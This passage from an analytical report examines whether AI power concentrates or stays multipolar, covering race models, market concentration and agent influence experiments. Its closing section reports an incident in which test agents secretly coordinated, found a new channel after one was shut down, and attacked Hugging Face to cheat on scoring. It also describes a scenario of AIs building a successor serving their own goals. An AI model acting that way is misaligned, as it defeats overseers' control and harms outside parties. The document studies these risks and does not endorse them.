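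Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could decide to race despite knowing the danger. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, and they consider the two outcomes equally disastrous. They will race, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%, the Americans would do better to hold back.

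### Ending the rivalry by agreement

A balance could also end without a conquest. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how a singleton might form after several AI powers had emerged. One of them might make a second technological leap, or groups of loyal AI copies might grow larger than organisations whose members trust one another less. The powers might also unite by treaty, which would be easier if AI helped them check that everyone complied.

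*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes two agreements of this kind. In one, the nuclear powers move all advanced AI development to a single complex of data centres, with inspections to make sure nobody is running a secret project. They eventually build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. In the other, they keep separate projects and hold one another back by threatening sabotage, until they sign a treaty that AI systems enforce. The treaty prevents any country from taking over a large part of the others, and each country can verify that the AI systems will obey it.

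The post classes both outcomes as multipolar, since no country can dominate the rest. They could also be singletons in Bostrom's sense, because a single arrangement would settle the most important questions for everyone. They would stop being multipolar if one government gained control of the shared superintelligence or the treaty's enforcement systems.

The post estimates that the leading project is twice as likely to try for dominance as for a shared outcome, but three times as likely to avoid catastrophe if it tries for a shared outcome than if it tries for dominance. This gives a 17% chance of a unipolar outcome, a 25% chance of a multipolar one and a 58% chance of a catastrophe that destroys or disempowers humanity. These numbers are one person's guesses, but they show how a unipolar outcome could be less likely than a multipolar one even if the leading project is more likely to aim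 for it.

AI systems might go further and merge. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI, has suggested that two AIs with different goals could jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted combination of both. Suppose one AI controls 60 units of resources and the other 40, and that a war would destroy 20 units. If the stronger AI has a 60% chance of winning the remaining 80, it can expect 48 units from war and the weaker AI 32. A successor that devoted 60 units to the stronger AI's goals and 40 to the weaker AI's would be better for both.

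Merging would avoid the problem that kept A and B apart, because neither partner would survive separately to betray the other. But each AI would need to check that the successor had the agreed goals and that its partner had not kept a copy of itself or some computers in reserve. If the merger succeeded, the successor could be as powerful as a conqueror.

People might have no say in such a deal. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, includes an ending in which American and Chinese AIs design a common successor, supposedly to keep the peace between the two countries. The successor serves the AIs' own goals instead of those of the people who approved it.

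### Checks inside a country

Governments and courts could also limit a leader, if they acted while they still had the power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that AI already makes important decisions, such as those about loans and job applications, and that laws written for products or websites do not cover much of this power. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal rights.

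Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. An AI that people rely on for information might have a lot of epistemic power but no physical power. They want to divide authority among many institutions, as a federal constitution does, so that each can check the others. For example, if a welfare agency let one company's AI decide claims, a court could insist on reasons for each decision, and the legislature could require the agency to use a second supplier.

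These checks would work best against a company or an AI inside a democracy. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their proposals assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, and leave other political systems for separate study. A court in one country also couldn't do much about a government that was leading the race in another. Even at home, the checks might fail if they came too late. Katzke and Futerman warn that if a superintelligence could defeat foreign armies, the few people controlling it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.

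In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal sees this as evidence that there is no stable balance between AI companies and the state. The episode shows that a government can punish a leading AI company but may find the company's product hard to give up.

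### How a slowdown would change a lead

Countries or companies might agree to slow AI development instead of merging their projects or threatening one another. The effect on the leader's advantage would depend on the terms. Suppose a leader's best system scores 120 on some test of ability, a follower's scores 100, and both improve by 20 points a year. The table shows the scores each would have after two years under different arrangements.

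| Arrangement | Leader | Follower | Gap | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 160 | 140 | 20 | 1 year |
| Both improve half as fast | 140 | 120 | 20 | 2 years |
| Nobody may go above 130 | 130 | 130 | 0 | None |
| Only the leader slows to half speed | 140 | 140 | 0 | None |
| Only the follower slows to half speed | 160 | 120 | 40 | 4 years |

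If both sides slow down equally, the gap in ability stays the same but the lead in time doubles. The follower could still narrow that lead by using the extra time to study and copy what the leader had already done. A ceiling helps the follower most, so the leader would probably accept one only if it feared an accident or an attack more than it valued its lead. Export controls on chips can have the effect in the last row, so a country might see a rival's call for restraint as an attempt to stay ahead.

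A voluntary promise to slow down would have a less predictable effect. The gap would close if only the leader kept the promise and grow if only the follower did. Secret work could produce the same results under a formal treaty, so inspectors would have to look at what laboratories were training and using internally, because a laboratory could stop releasing models but continue to improve them.

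## Whether use concentrates on one system

Rivals might unite against a company or state that tried to seize control, but they would have less reason to unite against a product they were all choosing to buy. If firms, governments and individuals each decided that one AI system suited them best, its owner could gain power over all of them without threatening anyone. Two mathematical models describe the combined effect of such choices. In one, early chance events determine a permanent winner. In the other, the result depends on how many suppliers are nearly as good as the best.

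### How an early lead can settle a market

The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models two technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but they also care how many people have already chosen each one. Each customer picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

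Suppose customers value the AI system they naturally prefer at 10 and the other at 7.5. Suppose also that each earlier customer of a system adds 1 to its value, perhaps because more people have written guides and add-ons for it.

| Customer | Naturally prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
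| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

Customers 5 and 8 have the same tastes, but by the time customer 8 arrives, A's lead has grown from two to three, which outweighs their preference of 2.5 for B. Everyone who comes later will also choose A. If B's supporters had happened to arrive first, everyone would have ended up with B.

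*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical summary, treats the contest between two technologies as a random walk that stops when either one gets far enough ahead. In this example the required lead is three customers, so technology A's chance of winning is its current lead plus three, divided by six. That chance is 50% at the start, 67% when A is one customer ahead and 83% when it is two ahead. The contest takes nine customers on average.

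The system that more customers naturally prefer is more likely to win, but not certain to. If 60% preferred A, B would still win about 23% of the time. If earlier customers had a weaker effect, adding 0.24 each instead of 1, a system would need a lead of 11 customers to lock in, and B would win only about 1% of the time.

Lock-in also requires the benefit of popularity to keep growing. If earlier customers could never add more than 2 to a system's value, this benefit could not outweigh a preference of 2.5, and A and B would share the market indefinitely. Arthur noted this possibility in a first version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He also described two cotton-spinning machines that shared their market into the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle more grades of cotton. Specialised AI models might coexist for a similar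 reason.

The usual examples of lock-in are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder. Other economists dispute that these were costly mistakes, and point out that anyone who could profit from a better technology has a reason to pay people to switch. This objection matters more for AI than in Arthur's model, where nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. Customers in the model also choose only once, whereas a firm can change its AI supplier or use several at the same time.

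### Popularity and quality together

Arthur's model has two contestants from the beginning. In 2001, Bianconi and Barabási, in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, studied a network that newcomers keep joining. Each newcomer links to existing members, and its chance of choosing a particular one is proportional to that member's quality multiplied by the number of links it already has. Applied to three AI suppliers, the rule gives results like these:

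| Supplier | Quality | Customers | Quality × customers | Present share | Chance of getting the next customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Newer | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 31.25% | 40% |
| Newest | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 6.25% | 10% |

The old supplier is still the next customer's most likely choice, but its share is falling because its chance of being chosen is lower than its current share. The other two suppliers are gaining share.

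In the long run, such a network can develop in three ways. If all members have the same quality, the oldest has the most links, but its share shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the network's size, so it falls to a tenth when the network grows a hundredfold. If quality varies and many members are close to the best, better newcomers overtake older members, though even the best one's share eventually shrinks towards zero. If hardly any are close to the best, the best one keeps a fixed share of all links however large the network grows. Bianconi and Barabási compare this to Bose-Einstein condensation, in which a large fraction of the particles in a very cold gas settle into the lowest energy state.

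They give a simple rule for cases where quality, q, runs from 0 to 1 and the number of members at each level is proportional to (1 − q)^λ. A higher λ means fewer members near the top. The best member keeps a fixed share only if λ is above 1, and their formulas imply that this share is 1 − 1/λ.

| λ | Members within 0.1 of the highest possible quality | Best member's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
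| 0.5 | 3.2% | Shrinks towards zero |
| 1 | 1% | Shrinks towards zero |
| 2 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 75% |

A market with one dominant AI supplier might not always have the same one. According to *Dynamics of condensation in growing complex networks* (2008), any newcomer to a growing network that sets a new record for quality is a good candidate to become its dominant member, and AI developers break records every few weeks.

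### What pushes customers towards one supplier

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares AI with online platforms such as search engines and social networks. Many of those markets began with fierce competition and ended with one or two companies. The clearest similarity is in costs, since training a leading model is extremely expensive but serving one more customer is cheap. The same model can also write software, check contracts and plan holidays.

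Suppose the whole industry can earn $100 billion a year after running costs, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year on training to keep up. The market can support five developers. If training rises to $60 billion each, it can support only one, unless earnings also grow. With earnings of $300 billion, it could again support five. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether training costs or expected earnings would rise faster.

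Other forces that helped platforms are weaker in AI. People join a social network because their friends are there, but one person's use of ChatGPT does little for anyone else's. Developers do learn from customer data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents an economic model in which the market tips into monopoly if use improves an AI system fast enough compared with how quickly the data go out of date. Korinek and Vipra were less worried, because they did not consider customer data the main source of quality. They also cited the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can benefit more from data than the leader if each extra batch is worth much less than the one before.

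The leading developer could use its AI to speed up its own AI research, and its products could pull ahead until customers had no reason to buy anything else. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, which makes this more plausible than it was in 2024, provided that Anthropic's rivals have not sped up as much.

A large company can also build AI into products that people already use. Microsoft had the best opportunity to do this, with 450 million paid business subscriptions to its office software. But by January 2026 it had sold only 15 million subscriptions to its Copilot assistant, according to company figures in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). At most one in thirty office subscribers therefore had Copilot.

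Security might be a better way to hold on to customers. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* argues that if attackers use the best available model, banks and software companies must buy one at least as good to defend themselves. The same could happen in lawsuits and financial trading. Customers who face an opponent will pay a lot for a slightly better model, but a cheap one may be good enough for summarising emails.

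### What keeps them spread out

So far, many customers have used more than one supplier. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to many companies' models. He found that applications commonly used several models at once. New models gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. Some took customers from competitors, while others mainly attracted new use.

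In a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% used at least two AI models and 53% used three or more. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 67%, followed by Google's Gemini at 48% and Claude and DeepSeek at about 25% each. These figures add up to more than 100% because each person was counted once for every assistant they used. ChatGPT could therefore reach nearly everyone without accounting for most of their AI use.

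Businesses seem more attached to their suppliers. Only 11% of business teams changed model supplier in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). Firms tend to add a second supplier without dropping the first. This adds work, since someone has to check each supplier's security and reconcile bills that count usage in different ways. A firm might eventually decide that slightly better results on some tasks aren't worth the extra work.

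Technical standards make it easier for customers to switch AI systems, but the more information a system holds about them, the harder it becomes to leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a shared protocol for connecting models to tools, which reduces the work of changing supplier. But stored memories, saved documents and each company's own tool formats still make it hard to leave, so switching could become more expensive even as prices fall. An assistant that has managed a firm's accounts for five years would be much harder to replace than a chatbot.

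Open-weight models, which were only a few months behind the best closed models in early 2026, give customers another way to leave a closed supplier. They can restrain prices even if few customers switch, because closed suppliers know that their customers could leave.

Governments have a political reason to avoid relying on one foreign company. In a forecast it calls speculative, Chatham House expects defence spending and fear of dependence to help more countries build their own AI industries, even if their systems are more expensive or less mature. It also thinks smaller countries have better prospects in applying AI and spreading it through their economies than in building the most advanced models. But a country that used its own software on top of an American model would reduce its dependence only a little.

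### Who has how much of the market

No single figure shows how concentrated AI use was at the end of 2026. The most recent estimates cover different months and count different things, including money, subscriptions and tokens.

The two largest independent developers have similar revenue. In August 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* reported that Anthropic had passed that annual rate by the end of July. Axios published *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* in late September. The figures come from unnamed sources, are unaudited, and are two months apart, so they do not show which company was ahead.

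Business spending has shifted much faster than total use. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% and Google's rose from 7% to 21%. These estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. *The Inference Bottleneck* points out that Menlo's figures are not comparable with those of the payments company Ramp. Menlo looks at which models businesses use, while Ramp counts paid subscriptions on corporate cards.

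*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates suppliers' shares of the market for running models and measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of their percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal firms score 5,000, and five score 2,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The paper calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, but under US regulators' 2023 guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

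OpenRouter has the most recent data on use, but its customers are unusually willing to switch, and large companies often buy directly from an AI laboratory. This matters because, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, whether the market appears concentrated depends heavily on how economists define it.

| What it measures | Date | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on language models | 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic |
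| Market for running models | Early 2026 | OpenAI 34%, DeepSeek 13%, top four firms 81% | The result depends on what counts as the market |
| People using each assistant | Early 2026 | ChatGPT 67%, Gemini 48%, Claude 25% | 237 tech-savvy people, most using several |
| Tokens sent through OpenRouter | July 2026 | Closed models from the four leading American laboratories 23% in total | One marketplace, where switching is easy |

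Closed models' share of use on OpenRouter appears to have fallen sharply. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares about 80% of tokens in mid-2025 with 23% in July 2026, but the first figure covers all closed models and the second only those from four American laboratories. Total use of those laboratories' models was still growing. A supplier whose share falls from 80% to 23% still grows if the market becomes more than three and a half times as large.

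A share of tokens can also be very different from a share of money. In 2025 closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open ones $0.23. At those prices, if closed models handled 23% of tokens and open models the rest, closed models would receive about 71% of the money. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that closed models did more of the tasks that earn customers money, while open ones did more of the cheap, high-volume tasks. It also found that price alone explained little about which model people used.

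Use can also be more concentrated in particular kinds of work than it is on average. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) found that in 2025 a small number of commercial suppliers handled most of the translation, programming, legal and health tasks on OpenRouter. A government that needs a model for its health service may therefore have fewer good options than the overall figures suggest.

### The companies underneath

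The developers compete, but many depend on the same suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics chips in data centres in early 2024. That figure excludes the chips Google designs for itself, and Amazon and Microsoft have since developed their own. Cloud computing is less concentrated, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold most of that market.

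These companies are also investors. Microsoft put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI and for a time was its only cloud provider, while Google and Amazon have backed Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use its position to strangle OpenAI once it had competing models of its own. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into these three partnerships. The inquiry made sense because a cloud company could limit competition among laboratories without owning the most popular model.

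Suppose five laboratories each account for 20% of AI use, but four of them rent their computers from the same cloud company. The market for models would score 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, yet the cloud company could raise costs or cut off service for 80% of users. It might not want to, since it would lose its best customers, but a government that controlled it could have other reasons to do so.

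### Which model fits

The evidence so far fits Bianconi and Barabási's crowded field better than Arthur's lock-in. OpenAI had about 65% of the market in early 2023, a bigger lead than any in the worked example, and lost almost half of that share in three years. Anthropic and DeepSeek arrived later and grew quickly. Korinek and Vipra's evidence on quality also fits a crowded field. In November 2024, users choosing between answers would have preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time.

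OpenAI's share has fallen less than that of a first mover with average products would have, so its decline does not show that popularity is unimportant. If all suppliers had been equally good, the oldest one's share would have halved by the time the market had grown fourfold. Spending on generative AI was around $3 billion in 2023, by one estimate, and business spending alone reached $37 billion in 2025. These figures do not cover exactly the same things, but the market clearly grew much more than fourfold while OpenAI kept about half of its original share.

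Neither model was designed for customers who use several suppliers, or for suppliers whose quality keeps changing. The data also cover only a few years, most of them before AI assistants could remember much about their users. Arthur's process could still occur inside individual firms, where each task given to an assistant makes it more useful for the next. If that happened in most firms at once, market shares would stop changing even if better models kept appearing. The 11% of business teams that changed supplier in a year is already low for an industry in which the best model changes so often.

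### When a market share becomes political power

Competition authorities worry about market shares large enough to let a company raise its prices. For political power, the more important question is what would happen if the company refused to serve someone.

Suppose a supplier with 40% of AI use withdraws its service, and the other suppliers, who have the remaining 60%, can each handle 10% more work. They can take on only 6 of the missing 40 percentage points, so about a third of all AI use stops. At that capacity, any supplier with more than about 9% of the market could cause a shortage by withdrawing. If the others could handle 50% more work, the threshold would rise to a third. A shortage of computing power can therefore give a fairly small supplier a veto. Open-weight models are not much help to customers who lack the computing power to run them.

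A company's power also depends on who its customers are. A company with 60% of the market for holiday planning has little power over anyone, while one with 10% of the whole market might supply the systems that run a country's tax office, hospitals and air defences. The Pentagon had trouble doing without Anthropic even though the company had less than half of the market by every measure above.

A supplier can also influence people without withdrawing anything, by deciding how its model answers them. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a handful of developers make these decisions for users everywhere, and that governments can pressure those developers. For example, a country that provides 15% of a developer's revenue might demand that the developer make its model avoid certain subjects. If a separate version for that country would be expensive,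 the developer might apply the restriction to everyone.

None of these shares would be enough for a unipolar outcome while governments could still take control of the company. Even a company that supplied all the world's AI would have to obey the state where it kept its computers, unless that state's police and army could no longer operate without the company.

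## Which agents sway the rest when many interact

A company can influence millions of people through its AI's answers. But those people also hear from one another and from other AI systems, and AI agents increasingly act on each other's output. What the members of this mixed population believe and do depends partly on who listens to whom and how readily each member changes its view, so the strongest system will not necessarily decide for the rest.

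### Repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple way for a group to reach agreement. Each member starts with a view that we can write as a number, such as the chance of a recession next year. It also has a fixed set of weights, adding up to 1, for its own view and the views of others. In every round, each member replaces its view with the weighted average of the views it listens to. If p(t) is the list of views after t rounds and T is the table of weights, then

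p(t) = T × p(t − 1)

The members eventually agree if each can influence every other, directly or through others, and if their views don't get stuck in a cycle. Two members who always adopt each other's view would swap views forever. If either gave some weight to its own view, they would eventually agree.

The final view is a weighted average of the members' starting views, and a member's influence weight is its share of that average. Attention from influential members adds more to a member's influence weight than attention from others.

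Suppose every user of an AI system gives it a weight of 0.3 and their own view 0.7. The system gives the users' average view a weight of 0.1, perhaps because its developer retrains it on their conversations, and its own view 0.9. If S is the system's influence weight, the users together have 1 − S, and

S = 0.9 × S + 0.3 × (1 − S)

This gives S = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If the system starts out certain that a recession is coming and the users start out certain that it isn't, their estimates change as follows.

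| Round | System's estimate | Users' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 48% |
| 3 | 80% | 59% |
| 5 | 77% | 69% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% |

The result is the same for any number of users. With a million users, the system has three million times as much influence as any one of them.

The system's influence depends on the ratio of the weight users give it to the weight it gives them. If users gave it a weight of 0.03 and it gave them 0.01, it would still have 75% of the influence, although agreement would take much longer. If it gave the users' average a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1, its share would fall to 50%. If it ignored users, its share would be 100%.

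### When a large group gets the truth

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the economists Golub and Jackson (2010) studied when a group that averages in this way will find the truth. They assumed that each member's first guess is the truth plus an independent error with a mean of zero. They proved that as the group grows, its final view approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

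Suppose each first guess is typically wrong by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10). A million people with equal influence would end up about 0.01 points from the truth, because their errors would almost cancel out. If an equally inaccurate AI system had 75% of the influence, everyone would end up about 7.5 points from the truth, and adding more users would not help.

People might still be right to listen to the system. If its first guess were typically wrong by only one point, the group would end up about 0.75 points from the truth, much closer than most users could get alone. The million users would do even better by ignoring the system and averaging their own guesses, but only if their errors were independent. People who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes, so a good AI system might be more accurate than the crowd.

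Suppose users instead split the weight of 0.3 equally among several systems, and each system gives users the same weight as before but gives the other systems none. Together the systems still have 75% of the influence. The table shows how far the group typically ends up from the truth if each system's first guess is wrong by about 10 points.

| Number of systems | Influence of each | Group's error if the systems err independently | Group's error if they all make the same mistake |
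|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 15% | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 3% | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Using more systems prevents any one from dominating, but it improves accuracy only if their mistakes differ. Developers who train on similar data, or on one another's outputs, may produce a monoculture, in which many systems tend to fail together. Even if the mistakes are independent, any fixed number of systems will still leave some error. Golub and Jackson showed that a large society cannot reliably reach the truth if a small, fixed group keeps getting a substantial part of everyone's attention.

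### Influence through position

An agent can be very influential even if few others listen to it directly. Golub and Jackson give the example of a long chain, which we can picture as AI agents passing on summaries. Suppose each agent gives a weight of 0.9 to the agent before it and 0.1 to the agent after it, while the first gives 0.9 to itself. Each agent then has a ninth of the influence of the one before. The first has about 89% of the total, although only the second agent reads its work. That first agent could be the least capable program in the chain, like the small agents that supplied data to larger models in the household Arbel and colleagues imagined.

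DeGroot's model also assumes that everyone starts with an opinion, but on a new subject most people may have none. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* extends the model to this case and finds that influence depends largely on who tells the others first. If an AI system and a newspaper are the only initial sources on an event, and 80% of equally well-connected people first hear about it from the system, the system will have roughly 80% of the influence. An assistant that people consult first could therefore shape opinion on new questions even if they trust it no more than other sources.

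The biggest simplification in both examples is that the weights never change. Real people may stop listening to a source that keeps getting things wrong and listen more to one that is usually right. A capable system may therefore gain influence where people can check its answers.

### Whose label wins

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether stronger models still prevail when a choice has no right answer and no system can gain influence by being correct. In its "naming game," a population of 24 AI agents uses three meaningless five-letter labels, and each agent remembers the last 20 labels it heard. At each step, the software picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker looks at its memory and chooses a label, which the listener adds to its own memory in place of the oldest one. The instructions offer no reward for agreeing, but nearly every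 population ends up using a single label.

Minegishi and colleagues mixed eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. Before the game began, they filled each agent's memory with a label assigned to its model. They tested seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini, with 108 games for each. In every family, the more capable the model, the more often its label won. The largest Gemma 4 model's label, for example, won 78% of games, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

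They also ran games with two models and 12 copies of each, where chance would give each model 50%.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Games won by the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games they played against one another, which is too close to chance to identify a leader. A stronger model therefore seems to need a substantial advantage to win reliably, and even then it loses some games.

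The larger models won because they were harder to move. If a label makes up a fraction m of an agent's memory, and there are only two labels, Minegishi and colleagues estimate the agent's chance of saying it as

m + w × m × (1 − m) × (2m − 1)

Here w measures how strongly an agent favours the most common label in its memory. An agent with w = 0 says each label as often as it appears in its memory, which is close to DeGroot's averaging. When 60% of an agent's memory is its original label, the largest Gemma model (w = 3.44) says that label 77% of the time, the smallest Gemma model (w = 2.52) 72%, and the smallest Qwen 3.5 model (w = 0.22) only 61%. The small Qwen model soon starts repeating other agents' labels, while the large models keep saying their original ones.

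Minegishi and colleagues suspect that larger models behave this way because they are better at following patterns in the text they are given. They estimated w from the same games it is supposed to explain, so they have not yet shown that w can predict the winner of a new game.

They also always used equal numbers of each model. Their equations suggest that extra copies could make up for a small difference in strength. With two labels, the one with the larger product of w and popularity should spread. On that basis, the smallest Gemma model should beat the largest if it starts with more than 58% of the agents, but the smallest Qwen model would need 93% to beat the largest Qwen. These figures are rough because the equations become less accurate once agents begin repeating one another's labels.

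### Small groups that refuse to change

In DeGroot's model, one member that never changes its view eventually persuades everyone who keeps listening to it. If 99 members of a group of 100 listen equally to everyone and the hundredth never changes its view, the gap between that member's view and the others' shrinks by 1% each round and halves after 69 rounds.

Conventions are harder to change gradually. A driver gains nothing by switching to the other side of the road until most other drivers do. In experiments with people, a committed minority generally had to reach about 25% of the group before everyone else adopted its convention.

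Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for similar thresholds in AI. They tested four models, each in populations made up only of that model, usually with 24 agents. In each round, paired agents each chose a name at the same time, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they did not. Once a population had settled on one name, the researchers added agents that always used another.

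The share of stubborn agents needed to change everyone's choice ranged from 2% to 67%. With Llama 3, this took a single agent in a population of 48, while with the older Llama 2, overturning the more popular name took two thirds of the population. The threshold was also much lower for some names than for others.

Populations of Llama 3.1 agents strongly favoured the name M over Q, which nobody could have predicted by testing one agent alone. An agent with no memory chose almost equally between the two names, but by its third interaction it was more likely to choose M. A population that started with everyone using Q switched to M without any stubborn agents.

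*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of agents it takes to move a population from one convention to another, for every pair of eight conventions. In simulated populations of a DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents could bring about one such change, but reversing it took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible in one step, however many agents promoted them.

A convention that can withstand a direct challenge may still be overturned in stages. Suppose it takes 55% of a population to move everyone directly from A to B, but only 20% to move them from A to C and 25% from C to B. A committed group of 25% could then reach B by promoting C first. Flint and colleagues found cases like this, but fewer than 10% of the two-step routes needed a smaller total commitment, adding both steps together, than the direct route. A few conventions repeatedly appeared as useful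 intermediate steps, so someone defending a population might monitor those especially closely.

A small group's influence also depends on timing. In one simulation, a group making up 14% of the population got its preferred convention adopted by briefly promoting an intermediate one and then switching. Promoting the preferred convention from the start required 17%. If the group had switched too late, the population would have settled on the intermediate convention. A small group can therefore have a large effect without being able to control the result.

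### What best predicts influence

No experiment has varied capability, position, stubbornness and number of copies at the same time, but we can compare the last two using DeGroot's model. Suppose 100 agents all listen equally to one another. If ten are copies of the same model, together they have 10% of the influence. Doubling the number of copies while keeping the total at 100 raises their share to 20%. If the ten copies instead give the other 90 agents a tenth as much attention as before, their share rises to about 53%.

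Stubbornness is therefore the best predictor of influence among agents that others still listen to. It also helps explain why the more capable models won the naming game. Extra copies of a model increase the attention it gets, but they help much less if they are easily persuaded.

An agent's position can matter more than its stubbornness or capability. An agent that never changes its mind has no influence if nobody hears it, while the first agent in a chain can be highly influential with only one direct listener. Capability is the least reliable predictor of influence when a question has no right answer. It should matter more when people or agents can recognise good answers, and Minegishi and colleagues cite research in which agents with correct answers influenced others most. In disputes over money or territory, bargaining power also matters.

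### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit security flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test, and attacked the company to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI while investigating for METR. In *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, Shivam writes that one agent set up the main message board and more than 50 others found it within hours. Over the next several days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, shared their research, and divided large problems into smaller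 tasks.

One agent became an important coordinator and issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of the 30 agents whose records the investigators examined, nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even so, the coordinator seems to have reached many agents indirectly, as the first agent in a chain does. Many of the agents probably had the same abilities, so the coordinator's position seems to explain its reach better than superior capability does.

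Whether the agents were one system or many depends on the level we count at. More than one model took part. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, but the company had not told them to work together or attack anyone. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents seemed to treat one another as peers, and that some sacrificed their own chances of success to help the group. One wrote, "We should obey collective", then hesitated before trying an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

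When OpenAI shut down an earlier channel that the agents used to communicate, they found another, so to some extent they acted as one. But about 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, at least one refused to take part, and about 90% of the assignments came from agents other than the main coordinator. The group looks more like a hastily formed organisation than a single agent. It could still do things that none of its members could have done alone, so counting it as 1,200 separate agents would underestimate its power.

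### Laws, budgets and human vetoes

The naming games included no people, and both Ashery and colleagues and Flint and colleagues leave mixed groups of people and AI for later research. The labels had no consequences outside the game, and no agent had to justify its choice to a court or answer for a mistake. So the results are most relevant to choices that nobody in an institution cares much about, such as which file format to use or what to call a new category of expense. Even these choices can matter later if they determine which systems work together or which expenses get noticed.

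There is less evidence about more important decisions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores what might happen if interacting AI agents helped run a power grid and a welfare system. In its scenarios, trading agents follow one another and make energy prices unstable, while welfare agents develop an implicit way of scoring people. These scenarios are hypothetical and don't show how likely such problems are.

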